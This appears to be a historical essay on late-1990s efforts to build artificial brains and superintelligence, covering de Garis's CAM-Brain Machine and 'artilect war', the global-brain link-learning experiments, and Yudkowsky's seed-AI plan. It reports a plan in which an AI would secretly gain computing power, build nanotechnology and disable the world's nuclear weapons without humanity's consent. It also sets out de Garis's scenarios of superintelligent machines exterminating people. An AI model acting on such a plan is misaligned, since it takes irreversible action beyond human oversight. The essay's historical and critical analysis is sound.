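*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes the design as of December 1998. Each module grows in a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or 13,824 in all. *An artificial brain* (De Garis and Korkin, 2001) explains how the module grows. The cells start blank, and the chromosome determines which become neurons and gives every cell six growth bits, one for each face.

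At the first tick, each neuron turns its neighbors into axons, which carry signals away from it, or dendrites, which carry signals toward it. A growth bit of 1 produces an axon and a 0 produces a dendrite. At later ticks, a blank cell that touches an axon or dendrite becomes the same kind of cell if its neighbor's bit for that face is 1, and it records which neighbor it grew from. After several hundred ticks, the branches have no room left to grow.

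The module can then carry one-bit signals. A signal moves along an axon until the axon meets a dendrite, then along the dendrite to a neuron. There it raises or lowers a counter by 1, depending on another bit of the chromosome. When the counter passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter returns to zero. The chromosome has 91,008 bits, made up of one position bit for each of the 1,152 places where a neuron can go, six growth bits for each cell and six sign bits for each neuron.

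To score a module, the machine feeds it chosen inputs and compares its output with a target curve, such as the changing angle of a robot's leg. The output is a series of 0s and 1s, which the machine converts into a curve by adding a copy of a fixed sequence of numbers for every 1. For example, if the sequence is 1, 4, 9, 5, −2, two 1s in a row produce two copies, one tick apart, which add up to 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. A module is fitter when the total gap between its curve and the target is smaller.

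The machine breeds a population of 30 to 100 modules for 200 to 600 generations. The largest run tests 60,000 modules for up to 1,000 ticks each, which requires 829 billion cell updates. An older machine from MIT took 69 minutes to do that many. De Garis and colleagues promised that the new machine would evolve a module in about a second. But at its top speed of 152 billion updates a second, the largest run would take more than five seconds.

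### Assembling a brain

Once a module was good enough, the machine would store it in memory and evolve the next one. People would decide what each module should do and draw the connections between them. A module could take inputs from up to 180 others.

The chips could hold only one module at a time. To run the brain, the machine would load a module, give it the saved signals from other modules, run it for 96 ticks, save its output and load the next one. After the last module, it would start again.

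Later descriptions of the machine give the brain as twice its earlier size. De Garis gave the price as $500,000, while *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on Goertzel's website, gives $400,000.

| | Design of December 1998 | Figures from 2000 and 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable chips | 72 | 72 |
| Cell updates per second | 114 to 152 billion | 130 billion |
| Neurons per module | up to 1,152 | about 1,000 |
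| Modules in a brain | 32,768 | 64,000 |
| Neurons in a brain | 37.7 million | 75 million |

De Garis and Korkin wrote that this was fast enough to control a robot in real time, but figures in the earlier paper suggest otherwise. According to that paper, such control requires running every module for 50 to 100 ticks, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 ticks a second. If 64,000 modules share 130 billion cell updates a second, each module gets only about 147 ticks a second. The machine could have run a brain of up to about 18,800 modules at 500 ticks a second.

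### The robot kitten and other demonstrations

The brain was to control a robot kitten named Robokoneko, from the Japanese words for robot, child and cat. De Garis chose a kitten partly to attract media coverage that would bring in more funding. It would be about 25 centimeters long, with 23 motors, a camera and microphones, and would communicate with its brain by radio.

Testing thousands of candidate modules on a physical robot would have been far too slow, so the team simulated one. The full simulation also ran too slowly on a PC. In *Building Artificial Brains*, a paper for a course taught by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, McLennan (1999) reported that the team had switched to a simpler kitten made of blocks and set the starting values by hand. By March 1999 they had evolved movements such as "walk", "bow" and "stretch" for this model, but no physical kitten existed.

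The team also used software to simulate the evolution of other modules. One was meant to output a steady 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was on, and a steady 0 otherwise. After about 20 generations, the best candidate got 240 of 256 outputs right, and 15 of the 16 errors were due to the time signals took to cross the cube.

A more ambitious module was meant to detect a moving line, as some cells in a cat's brain do. Over 90 ticks, it fired 35 more times for a line moving across a grid than for random dots. De Garis and colleagues called this "quite an achievement" and admitted they had no idea how the circuit worked. But they compared the line only with random dots, so a module that responded to any regular pattern would also have passed the test.

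Xilinx stopped making the chips while Korkin was building the machine, and he had to test the remaining ones himself. The first machine reached ATR in early 1999 but still had faults, and according to de Garis, true evolution experiments could not begin until mid-2000. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) and *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results. Both covered single modules, which had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them.

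Some modules evolved on the machine, including one that could detect whether a line was moving up or down. Others evolved badly or not at all, and de Garis had no theory to explain why. Nobody had assembled a large brain on the machine, although it had room for one and Guinness listed it as the world's largest artificial brain.

### Whether the modules would work together

The team argued that a module of 1,000 neurons was too complex for people to design, yet it expected people to design the connections among 32,000 modules. McLennan considered this a far larger task than designing one module, and thought it contradicted the team's reliance on evolution. He found it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving the connections as well.

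A module can also earn a high score by itself and still fail in a brain. An engineer chooses its inputs during evolution, but in the brain they come from other modules, whose outputs may be late, inaccurate or unlike anything in its tests. Its mistakes then pass to the next module. De Garis and colleagues expected chains of 20 or more modules. If each module in a chain of 20 were right 96 percent of the time, and any error spoiled the result, the chain would be right only 44 percent of the time.

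An animal's brain can correct some of these mismatches by learning, but the modules could not change once they had evolved. The team suggested that signals circulating inside a module might act as a memory. They outlined a test in which a module would learn to respond to a bell, as Pavlov's dogs did, but had not yet evolved a module that could pass it.

They also planned to begin with groups of about ten modules, test each group as a unit, and build larger groups from the ones that worked. This would have caught many failures early but taken more work than they had allowed for. They estimated that an engineer needed half an hour to specify a module and its connections, so four engineers could finish a brain of 32,000 modules in two years. That estimate included no time to redesign modules that did not evolve or did not work together.

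The profile on Goertzel's website raises a different doubt. The machine required an exact correct output for each input, but much of what a mind learns, such as how to deal with other people, has no single right answer.

### The end of the project at Starlab

In February 2000 de Garis moved to Starlab, a private research institute in Brussels, which bought one of the machines. The Brussels government also granted him a million dollars to build a brain for a small robot. He had missed his target of a billion neurons by a factor of 13, but he wrote in Times Higher Education that a second machine would be able to handle that many.

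De Garis's account of what happened next appears in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, a message by the writer Damien Broderick (2002). This is only de Garis's side of the dispute, and he was bitter about it. According to the message, the machine often cut off the power in Starlab's old building and worked properly only after a move to a larger one. Starlab did not pay the full price, and the machine's designer eventually switched it off over the internet. De Garis had seen it running for only about a month. He had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and hoped that a loan would settle the debt, but the institute went bankrupt. It closed on 12 June 2001, according to *Starlab*, a physics forum post by christaltman.

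Of the four machines in the world, one was still at ATR, one was at Starlab, Korkin had one in the United States, and the fourth had gone from a Belgian speech-processing laboratory to a bioinformatics company. In 2002 de Garis thought the ones in Japan and Europe were probably sitting unused. By then he was at Utah State University, looking for money for a new machine and working on quantum algorithms, which he hoped would test every possible chromosome at once.

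The bankruptcy explains why the work stopped when it did, but it isn't evidence that a brain was close. After eight years, the team was still finding out which single modules it could evolve.

### The argument for an artilect war

De Garis used the word "artilect", from "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than people. He wrote his first essay on the subject in 1989, before finishing his doctorate. De Garis (1990) predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* that such machines would become the main issue in global politics.

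De Garis began by arguing that if chips kept improving at the same rate, a single atom could store a bit by about 2020. He and Korkin estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 bit operations a second and that an asteroid-sized computer could perform 10^55. De Garis accepted that computing power might not be enough to produce intelligence. But nature had built intelligent brains out of molecules, so he thought scientists would eventually learn to do the same, using molecular-scale tools that did not yet exist.

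He also thought progress would be very hard to stop. Families would keep replacing their household robots with cleverer ones, and neither the United States nor China could let the other have smarter robot soldiers. He expected the brain-building industry to be worth over a trillion dollars a year by 2020.

The next premise is that nobody could be sure artilects would spare humanity. De Garis compared the danger to the way people swat a mosquito without considering how remarkable it is. His own method made the problem worse, because engineers who evolve a mind cannot predict its behavior from its structure, and testing it might be dangerous. This is a good argument against evolving a powerful mind, but a weaker one against designing a mind that its builders can understand, as Yudkowsky hoped to do.

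De Garis then predicted that people would split into two camps. The Cosmists would regard building artilects as humanity's destiny and accept the risk of extinction. The Terrans would insist that the only way to remove the risk was never to build artilects. If the Cosmists went ahead, the Terrans would be willing to kill millions of them to save billions of others, and the Cosmists would prepare to defend themselves. De Garis expected the war late in the 21st century. By extending the trend in deaths from major wars since Napoleon's time, he estimated that it would kill billions, or "gigadeath". His essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* cites about 200 million political deaths in the 20th century.

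These last steps are the weakest. He inferred a deep split from his lecture audiences, which divided about evenly when he asked them to choose a side. But choosing a side in a lecture hall is very different from being willing to kill for it. The trend in deaths is little evidence of what people will fight over, and the great powers had avoided another world war since 1945 even though their weapons had become far more destructive.

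### Objections to the forecast

Some people told de Garis that humans could avoid the conflict by becoming artilects themselves through brain implants. He called this naive because people would not all change at the same rate. He argued that a grain of matter storing one bit per atom could have far more computing capacity than a brain, so a person with such an implant would be an artilect in human disguise. Terrans would fear these people even more because they would be hard to recognize.

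Another possibility was for the Cosmists to leave Earth. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to the Extropians list, Finney (1997) compared de Garis's forecast with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had suggested that AIs in space might leave the Earth alone for a time. In de Garis's book, the Terrans reject this option because the artilects could come back.

His forecast also depended on slow progress. He used "climbing time" to mean the period between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the point when their intelligence shoots upward. He thought that if this took less than about five years, the two camps would not have time to form, so there would be no artilect war. There might instead be a war between people and artilects, which people would have no chance of winning. He expected the climb to take at least ten years because the brain is so complex, and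 to begin no earlier than 2030. By this reasoning, the sharp jump Yudkowsky forecast would prevent de Garis's war but would not make the future safer.

Others doubted that artilects would cause a world war. The profile on Goertzel's website calls the conflict between supporters and opponents of AI real and inescapable, but says another world war would more likely be about religion, money or national pride. Knowledge (XXG)'s copy of the Wikipedia article *Hugo de Garis* quotes the AI researcher Chris Malcolm dismissing the scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". De Garis had asked the philosopher Peter Singer to write about the ethics of artilects, and Singer told him he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

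De Garis repeated the prediction in *The Artilect War*, a later conference paper with the same title as the book, while he was directing a "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University.

### Why he went on building

De Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He explained his Cosmist side by imagining an alien that visited the Earth three billion years ago and altered its bacteria so that they could never evolve into larger creatures. There would then have been no Einstein and no Beethoven. He thought that refusing to build artilects would be a similar loss, and the prospect of building something godlike filled him with religious awe. But the Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was also horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath".

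He also had practical reasons. He believed that human-level AI was decades away, and that until then robots could take over boring and dangerous work. He thought other people would build artificial brains even if he failed. He hoped that his standing as a brain builder would make people listen to his warning while they still had time to choose.

It was reasonable to say that a machine that had evolved a line detector was no threat to anyone, but waiting fits badly with his belief in "creeping Cosmism". He expected that by mid-century so many companies and armies would depend on artificial brains that it would be extremely difficult to slow the technology's development. If so, stopping would be easiest before the industry existed, and he was trying to create that industry. He expected to die peacefully in the 2030s and feared that the war would kill his grandchildren.

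## The internet as a global brain, 1995 to 2001

In Brussels, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen expected a superhuman intelligence to form out of the internet, with people as part of it, whereas de Garis expected people to fight over whether to build a superhuman machine. Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn of Los Alamos National Laboratory and the computer scientist Valentin Turchin worked on Principia Cybernetica, a project to build a complete philosophy on the study of evolving, self-regulating systems. They thought that people, computers and the links between them were becoming a single thinking system, or global brain. Vinge had listed a network that "wakes up" as one route to the Singularity but hadn't explained how this would happen. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed a mechanism and tested part of it on the web.

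In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), Heylighen traced the idea back to the ancient Greeks, who compared society to a body. H. G. Wells later imagined a "world brain" holding all knowledge, and Peter Russell introduced the name "global brain" in the early 1980s. Turchin contributed the concept of a metasystem transition, in which separate systems become parts of a larger one with its own level of control, as single cells did when they formed multicellular organisms. He expected something similar to happen to people.

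Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, divided the evolution of nervous systems into levels. Reflexes follow fixed connections, learning changes the connections, and thinking combines concepts that are not yet connected. The next level, "metarationality", is the ability to create new concepts and rules. Heylighen and Bollen put the web of 1996 at the level of reflexes because links stayed as their authors had made them, no matter how many people used them.

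### Links that strengthen with use

In the brain, according to a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active in close succession. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, treated web pages as neurons and visits as their activity. Every link has a strength, which three rules change:

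- **Frequency:** when a reader goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity:** when a reader goes from A to B to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- **Symmetry:** when a reader goes from A to B, the link from B to A gains 0.3.

Suppose a site has pages on pets, vets and insurance, all links start at zero, and ten readers each go from Pets to Vets to Insurance.

| Link | Rule | Gain per reader | Strength after ten readers |
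|---|---|---|---|
| Pets → Vets | Frequency | 1 | 10 |
| Vets → Insurance | Frequency | 1 | 10 |
| Pets → Insurance | Transitivity | 0.5 | 5 |
| Vets → Pets | Symmetry | 0.3 | 3 |
| Insurance → Vets | Symmetry | 0.3 | 3 |

If the site displays learned links once they reach a strength of 5, the Pets page now shows a direct link to Insurance that no author made. If the next ten readers all click it, its strength rises to 15, higher than that of the link to Vets. Readers who follow the new link and then continue to a fourth page start another link from Pets to that page, so a long path can eventually shrink to a single step.

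The rules can also connect pages that lead to the same page. If readers of a Farms page often go on to Vets, the symmetry rule adds a link from Vets back to Farms. Readers who go from Pets to Vets to Farms then create a link between Pets and Farms.

Bollen and Heylighen compared this to evolution, because transitivity and symmetry create new links and frequency selects the useful ones. Some new links are bad, such as the one from "cat" to "cheese" that forms when people go from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese". Bollen and Heylighen expected such links to fail because nobody would click on them. However, an unused shortcut still gains half a point whenever someone takes the long way, so its score doesn't drop, and it only falls behind more popular links.

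### The experiment with 150 nouns

To test the rules, Bollen and Heylighen made a page for each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts. They gave the 22,500 possible links small random strengths. A visitor started at a random noun, saw the ten nouns with the strongest links from it, and picked the one most closely associated with the starting noun. Visitors who didn't like any of the ten could ask for ten more. After each choice, the computer updated the link strengths and re-sorted the list.

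Bollen and Heylighen invited people through newsgroups and mailing lists. Over 600 took part in each of two runs, making about ten choices on average. The first run used only frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry.

The list for "mind" began as "table", "order", "figure", "party" and "question". After 4,200 choices across the whole network, the top five were "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education". Both networks were fairly well organized after only 2,500 choices. An analysis of the links in the second network found nine groups of related nouns, such as "authority", "control", "power" and "influence". The groups in the two networks overlapped by 76 percent, even though the starting link strengths and the participants differed. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second network first gained strength from transitivity or symmetry, before participants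 began choosing them directly.

Visitors to the network tended to end up in one cluster of strongly linked nouns, so nouns outside it got few visits and stayed poorly connected. Symmetry reduced this problem by creating links out of the cluster, but the nine groups still contain only 83 of the 150 nouns. Bollen and Heylighen accepted that two runs were too few to prove the result was stable.

The experiment is good evidence that simple rules can collect people's associations without anyone organizing them. But the participants were trying to pick the best association, while people on the web click for many reasons and often regret it. Bollen and Heylighen therefore suggested rewarding a link only if the reader stayed on the new page for a while or continued from it to another page.

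The web's software would also have to change, because transitivity requires a server to have a record of where a reader was two pages ago. A central database could track everyone's movements instead, but Heylighen thought this would be only a short-term solution because it didn't fit a network that nobody controls.

### Whether better linking amounts to thought

For the level of thinking, Heylighen and Bollen proposed spreading activation, as in Webmind, but with web pages as the nodes and the learned link strengths as the weights. Activation would start from the pages that match a search. Suppose your dog keeps licking the mirror, so you search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror", but no page discusses all three. Activation can spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and reach a page about animals that like to touch glass. Small programs called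 agents would carry the search from server to server. At each fork, an agent would split into copies and divide its activation among them, until the shares became too small.

This is a promising way to search, but the strength of a link records only how often people followed it, not why they did or whether the page they reached is true. The dog's owner still has to read about animals and glass and decide whether that explains the licking.

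Heylighen and Bollen also proposed links with defined meanings, such as "is a" or "has part", from which programs could draw conclusions. They wanted the web to discover rules as well. If most of the mirror-licking dogs on record had the same nervous disease, for example, it would infer that the licking was a symptom. They listed several existing techniques for this but acknowledged that nobody had yet integrated them. Their experiment had tested learning but not these parts of the plan, which most resembled thought.

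Heylighen replied that the global brain was never meant to think independently of people. He called the goal "intelligence amplification", in contrast to artificial intelligence. On this view, the dog owner's reasoning is part of the global brain's thinking. This answers the objection, but it also makes a library and its readers a thinking system. Heylighen more or less accepted this, writing that a society without computers also has a kind of collective mind, but one that needs decades to develop a new insight.

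The approach had one clear advantage over earlier AI projects such as Cyc, into which Lenat's staff had to enter common sense by hand. It could use the knowledge that millions of people were already putting on the web for their own reasons.

### Goertzel's plan for an intelligent internet

Goertzel had published his own proposal for a "WorldWideBrain" in 1996. Heylighen complained in Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that neither this nor any other proposal he had read was very clear about how the network would learn, think or solve problems. Goertzel answered that AI programs would do the reasoning. He developed the idea at book length in *Creating Internet Intelligence*, which came out on the last day of 2001.

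In April 2001, Goertzel described an internet with three kinds of computers. Ordinary PCs would run a program called WebWorld, which worked on small pieces of large AI problems. Commercial servers would handle jobs such as online sales. Clusters of AI servers, each cluster a separate mind, would give problems to the PCs and advice to the commercial servers. Some of these minds would be Webminds and others rival systems, and all would communicate in a common language. Such a server could read web pages for a user and reason about them, as well as rank them.

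Goertzel expected two metasystem transitions. In the first, the AI programs would interact so much that nobody could easily explain one part of the internet without referring to the whole. He bet that this would take no more than ten years. In the second, people would merge with the network. In the book's last chapter, *An Initial Architecture for Internet Intelligence*, Goertzel (2002) called the stage before this merger the "Intelligent Internet" and said engineers were already building it.

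According to passages from *Creating Internet Intelligence* reproduced on organism.earth, Goertzel believed that the internet already had enough computing power to surpass human intelligence in many ways, and lacked only people who understood how to use it. Nobody could test this claim because Webmind, which was supposed to use that power, did not yet work.

A simulation by Goertzel, Yuri Macklakov and Vladimir Red'ko gave some reason for doubt. They evolved a population of web agents that could learn through neural networks and communicate in several ways. When food was plentiful, the agents evolved to spend 80 percent of their time mating and 20 percent solving tasks for food, and they ignored their more intelligent abilities. If intelligence brings no advantage, a network of capable programs may not become smarter. Reschke's 2005 review of the book *Creating Internet Intelligence* praised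 its vision but criticized it for neglecting this sort of evolutionary question.

### The Brussels workshop

Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group in 1996 as a small circle of people who had published on the subject. The group held its first workshop at the Free University of Brussels from 3 to 5 July 2001, three months after Webmind closed. According to the program, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), the organizers admitted at most 30 people and hoped to agree on a definition of the global brain.

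Interviewing Heylighen later for H+ Magazine, Goertzel recalled that the participants had disagreed on two main questions. One was whether the global brain already existed or would appear only after some dramatic change. The other was whether it would emerge by itself or somebody would have to engineer it. Heylighen's answer to both was "in the middle".

In an abstract published by the Global Brain Group, Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University objected to the idea of the internet as a global brain. He argued that brains evolved because they helped whole animals survive and reproduce, and that evolution can produce such an organ only if many competing units copy themselves with variations. Because there is only one internet, evolution can't select for the intelligence of the whole, however cleverly its parts interact. Parts of the internet could develop brains, though, if they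 became units that reproduce.

In his own talk, Heylighen argued that society needed a global brain. As trade and communication became faster, people had more information than they could handle, and a small disturbance could grow into a worldwide crisis. A global brain would filter the information and help people control the crises. This doesn't answer Edmonds, because society could need a global brain without getting one. Heylighen argued elsewhere that people and groups who joined the network would outcompete those who stayed out. That would explain why the network grows, but not why it would become intelligent as a whole.

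Edmonds's argument is weaker against Goertzel, who planned to design the intelligence rather than wait for it to evolve. Edmonds thought such efforts would probably produce just a computer.

### Who would hold the goals

Heylighen compared the global brain to a market, which nobody runs but responds to what people want. If people wanted less pollution, the global brain would direct them to cleaner products. It could also find jazz for one person and baroque music for another. He didn't think it could escape human control, because it would cease to exist if people stopped using it. If it had bad side effects, a body representing all users could change its rules.

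The claim that people could simply stop using the network conflicts with his argument that nonmembers would fall behind. Each person would have a reason to stay even if everyone would prefer to shut it down together.

Another worry was that popular links would crowd out minority views. Heylighen replied that authors' own links would remain, and that each page would adapt to the people who read it. This answer works well for a specialist page, such as one on quantum gravity, but less well for pages that everyone uses.

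At the workshop, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued in *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain* that the best-connected parts of a global brain would have to be machines, and that its values would depend on the machines' values. He started from the finding that neurons in mammal brains of any size are on average about 2.6 connections apart. Larger brains achieve this by having more connections per neuron, but a person can know only about 200 other people well. By a rough calculation, 200 contacts each would put only about a million people within 2.6 steps of one another. To include six billion, each person would need almost 6,000 contacts. Hibbard wanted people to design machines that promote human happiness and have no interests of their own, and warned that companies and governments would be tempted to build selfish ones.

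Heylighen's FAQ calls the fear that AI will replace people groundless, on the theory that "something plus brain" is always greater than the something alone. This theory is true only if adding a person never slows the machine down.

### What would count as self-improvement

Bollen and Heylighen's network could change its links but not its learning rules. They had chosen the three rules and the bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and they called the last two values "largely arbitrary". Heylighen later suggested "second-order learning", in which the system would try different values, compare the resulting recommendations with what users liked, and keep the values that worked best. This resembles the modest tuning of numerical settings planned for Webmind 1.0. To improve itself in the stronger sense, the network would have to invent better rules, an ability that belongs to the untested level of metarationality.

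In 2000 Heylighen saw no obstacle in principle to giving the web's algorithms a capacity for self-improvement. He added that people would first have to make sure the system wouldn't develop in unwanted ways.

If the global brain includes people, however, it has always improved itself, because they keep writing better software. This is close to the social growth that Hanson had described in 1998, and it gives no particular reason to expect a sudden jump. Goertzel did expect a jump, in which an AI that rewrote its own code would make the global brain superintelligent and sweep its human members along.

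### Heylighen's later theory

In the 2011 H+ interview, Heylighen thought he had roughly forecast recommendation systems and smartphones but had missed wikis. Links with defined meanings had made little progress. He said their advocates had underestimated how hard it is to agree on precise categories for a world that keeps changing. He also called commercial secrecy a major obstacle, because outsiders couldn't tell whether Google or Amazon ranked an item higher for money.

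By then he expected progress to follow an S-shaped curve, growing rapidly, then slowing and eventually leveling off, and he suspected the slowdown had begun around 2000. Goertzel still expected AIs to become superintelligent, and thought some would eventually leave the global brain behind.

Heylighen had turned to studying how independent people and programs can coordinate without a supervisor. He described the world in terms of agents and "challenges", or situations that prompt them to act. One agent's action creates a challenge for others, as when an unfinished Wikipedia article prompts the next reader to improve it. According to web3.lu, the Global Brain Institute opened at his university in January 2012 to develop a mathematical theory of how information spreads through such a network.

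## The plan to build a seed AI by 2010, 1999 to 2001

Yudkowsky wanted to recruit internet users to build a superhuman intelligence, whereas Heylighen expected them to become part of one. On 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky wrote in his notes that he might be able to "map out the full Path to the Singularity". According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on Timelines, he first told a mailing list about the plan that September. He published *The Plan to Singularity*, a 403K file, on 1 January 2000. It set a target date of 2010, though he would have preferred 2005.

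He had worked backwards from the seed AI he sketched in 1998, asking what software would have to exist just before it, and what before that. He stopped when he reached a programming language that he thought an ordinary team could write.

### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky treated 2010 as a deadline for AI rather than a forecast. He believed that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would lead to a war that could kill everyone. He guessed that if nobody hurried the technologies and none interfered with another, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, in 2040. To arrive before nanotechnology, AI would have to come ten years early, or uploading thirty. He also thought money could speed up AI much more easily than uploading.

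He based the nanotechnology date on a 1995 prediction of 2015 by Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, and moved it earlier after reports of breakthroughs and new investment. His case for expecting the war was vaguer. He argued that the new weapons would lack the built-in limits that had made nuclear war unlikely, but he found it difficult to picture how events would unfold. By 2010, neither the seed AI nor the weapons that had prompted its deadline existed.

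Yudkowsky also had a fallback in case nanotechnology came first. Researchers would design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and run it on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology should make possible. The AI would make up for its limited intelligence by searching through more possibilities.

### Aicore and Flare

In 1999, Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build. He therefore planned for a small paid team to write only the core of the AI and publish its source code for volunteers to improve, as volunteers had done with the operating system Linux. He expected venture capitalists to insist on secrecy, and he thought ten paid programmers would probably achieve less than one paid programmer with a thousand volunteers.

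He called the core Aicore. It would contain the general parts of the 1998 design, such as those for goals, causes and similarities, and other programmers would add domdules for their own subjects. For example, a company could write a domdule for cash-flow analysis. If Aicore could already look for anomalies, it would learn with experience to find them in cash flow. The first version, nicknamed Chrystalyn, would leave out most of the abilities a seed AI needs to alter its own design and learn new domains by itself.

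Yudkowsky expected that in early versions two domdules might work together only if whoever wrote one knew about the other. Twenty domdules form 190 pairs, so this could have taken a lot of work. He hoped many pairs would work together anyway because both could use the same causal domdule.

The first customers would be programmers. Aicore would help them find bugs and maintain large programs, which would give companies a reason to pay for better AI. This work would also give the AI practice with code, the subject a seed AI most needed to understand.

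Flare was to be the programming language for all this. Singularity Institute (2001), the overview published by the organization Yudkowsky had by then helped to found, called it the first "annotative" language, meaning that a program could attach notes to any piece of code or data. In Lisp, the language of Eurisko, the formula for adding 20 percent tax to a price is a list:

```
(* price 1.2)
```

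Anything added to the end of that list becomes another number to multiply by. Flare would store programs in XML, a text format in which every item has a label. In a simplified notation, the same formula might be:

```
<multiply>
  <variable>price</variable>
  <number>1.2</number>
  <note>adds 20 percent tax</note>
</multiply>
```

An AI could record what it notices about code as notes inside the code itself, because a program that has no use for a note can skip it. According to SourceForge's *Flare Programming Language* (2001), programmers could use a notation similar to Python instead of typing XML.

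This would have been convenient, but it did not solve the main problem, which was writing a program that could work out facts about code, such as that a particular line adds tax. Eurisko's units had already attached labeled facts to pieces of Lisp.

### From the compiler to the last run

Yudkowsky planned to develop Flare and Aicore side by side and gradually combine them.

| Stage | What it was to add |
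|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A first version of the language with its most useful features |
| Aicore One (Chrystalyn) | Basic reasoning software for programmers and companies |
| Flare One and Flare Two | The complete language, then Aicore built into it |
| Aicore Two | A worldwide pool in which AIs share the heuristics they learn |
| Self-optimizing compiler | An AI that can read and rewrite any code, including its own |
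| Aicore Three | Domdules that learn to work together without a programmer |
| Elisson | The seed AI |

He credited the idea of the self-optimizing compiler to Dan Clemmensen, another supporter of the Singularity. By this stage, volunteers would have written many domdules that understand Flare programs and translate other languages into Flare. The AI would also learn to translate Flare programs into fast machine code, and machine code back into readable Flare. It could then inspect its own program in the computer's memory, understand every part and optimize it.

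Yudkowsky didn't think this would be enough. Even by Aicore Three, he expected a superbly optimized program with some new tricks, but probably not one that could do scientific research. He also worried that the pool of shared heuristics would stop producing interesting results after two days, much as Eurisko had.

To get from there to Elisson, the programmers would explain the code, the design and the reasons behind it in a form the AI could use. They would give the AI the goal of thinking better, measured by how well it represents, predicts and manipulates reality. Then they would "add the spark of creativity". He did not explain how to do this, although he said all the earlier steps could succeed without producing a seed AI.

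If Elisson began to redesign itself creatively and then ran out of computing power, its makers would quietly rent the best supercomputers available, for "a few days and a couple of million bucks". Yudkowsky had earlier wanted to distribute the computation over the internet, but dropped the idea because it would attract regulators and protesters. If the supercomputers were too weak, the team would continue its research and wait for better ones.

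If the run worked, he expected the AI to pass human intelligence quickly and develop nanotechnology in a small basement laboratory. He guessed this would take a couple of days, but acknowledged that he was no expert and could be "totally off base". The AI would then disable the world's nuclear weapons. He wanted the engineers who understood the AI best to decide how to program it, not politicians or even their own organization's board, so the rest of humanity would have had no say.

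### Four years on a schedule and six without one

Yudkowsky gave dates only for the early stages and called them wild guesses. He hoped that Flare would be stable enough for AI work one to two years after he handed it to another programmer, and that Chrystalyn would do something impressive within two to three years. A version for businesses would take another year. He did not expect many users for at least four years, which would leave six years for "the rest of the work".

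Yudkowsky considered it pointless to schedule the later stages, which included the self-optimizing compiler and Elisson, so the 2010 date was set without an estimate of how long the hardest parts of the plan would take. The early stages were also far from ready. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he described Chrystalyn as "simply an idea".

Yudkowsky thought that $100,000 would be enough to start and that $300,000 would keep two programmers at work for three years, himself on Aicore and another on Flare. Development teams would need roughly $10 million, and a project fast enough to finish before nanotechnology arrived might need $100 million to $1 billion. Even Webmind's team of dozens had produced a system too slow to teach. Volunteers might have made up for a smaller staff, but Yudkowsky knew that they would want to see a working program first.

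### The Singularity Institute changes the plan

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Georgia. According to Timelines, its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Five weeks later, Yudkowsky marked large parts of his plan obsolete.

The Institute no longer planned to develop the AI as open source, and Yudkowsky thought an AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now expected.

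Yudkowsky attributed the change mainly to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in the new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". When he announced that paper in May 2000, he wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". Months earlier he had considered a mind too complex for a single project. The new theory was detailed, but nobody had tested it in a program, so it was weak evidence that a small team could now build one.

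Flare also became optional. In April 2001 Adrian Tymes, who had read the plan, objected that it relied on Flare to solve problems without specifying how. Brian Atkins replied that Flare would be nice to have but was not essential. The Institute planned to start coding the AI late that year, probably in Python. The plan no longer depended on an unfinished language, but the problems Tymes raised would remain in any language.

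### The milestones of August 2001

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) finally described what the team would try to make the AI do, and in what order. GISAI stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the Institute's name for its design. The first milestone was to get the parts working in isolation. The second was to get them all to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug the system until it produced that thought, but they could not write code specially for it.

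Three lines of work would follow. The first would deal with symbols, which in Yudkowsky's theory are the concepts that make up thoughts. The programmers would start by writing a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand. The AI might use it by matching the balls it sees, one to one, with a remembered set of three. More complicated symbols would come next, such as "three sets of four billiard balls", and then "number".

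The programmers would then delete the symbol for "three" and see if the AI could form it again. At first they would arrange the process in advance. Later they would put the AI in a simulated world where the idea of three billiard balls was obvious and useful, and let it form the symbol by itself. It would go on to form "three", and finally "number", which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.

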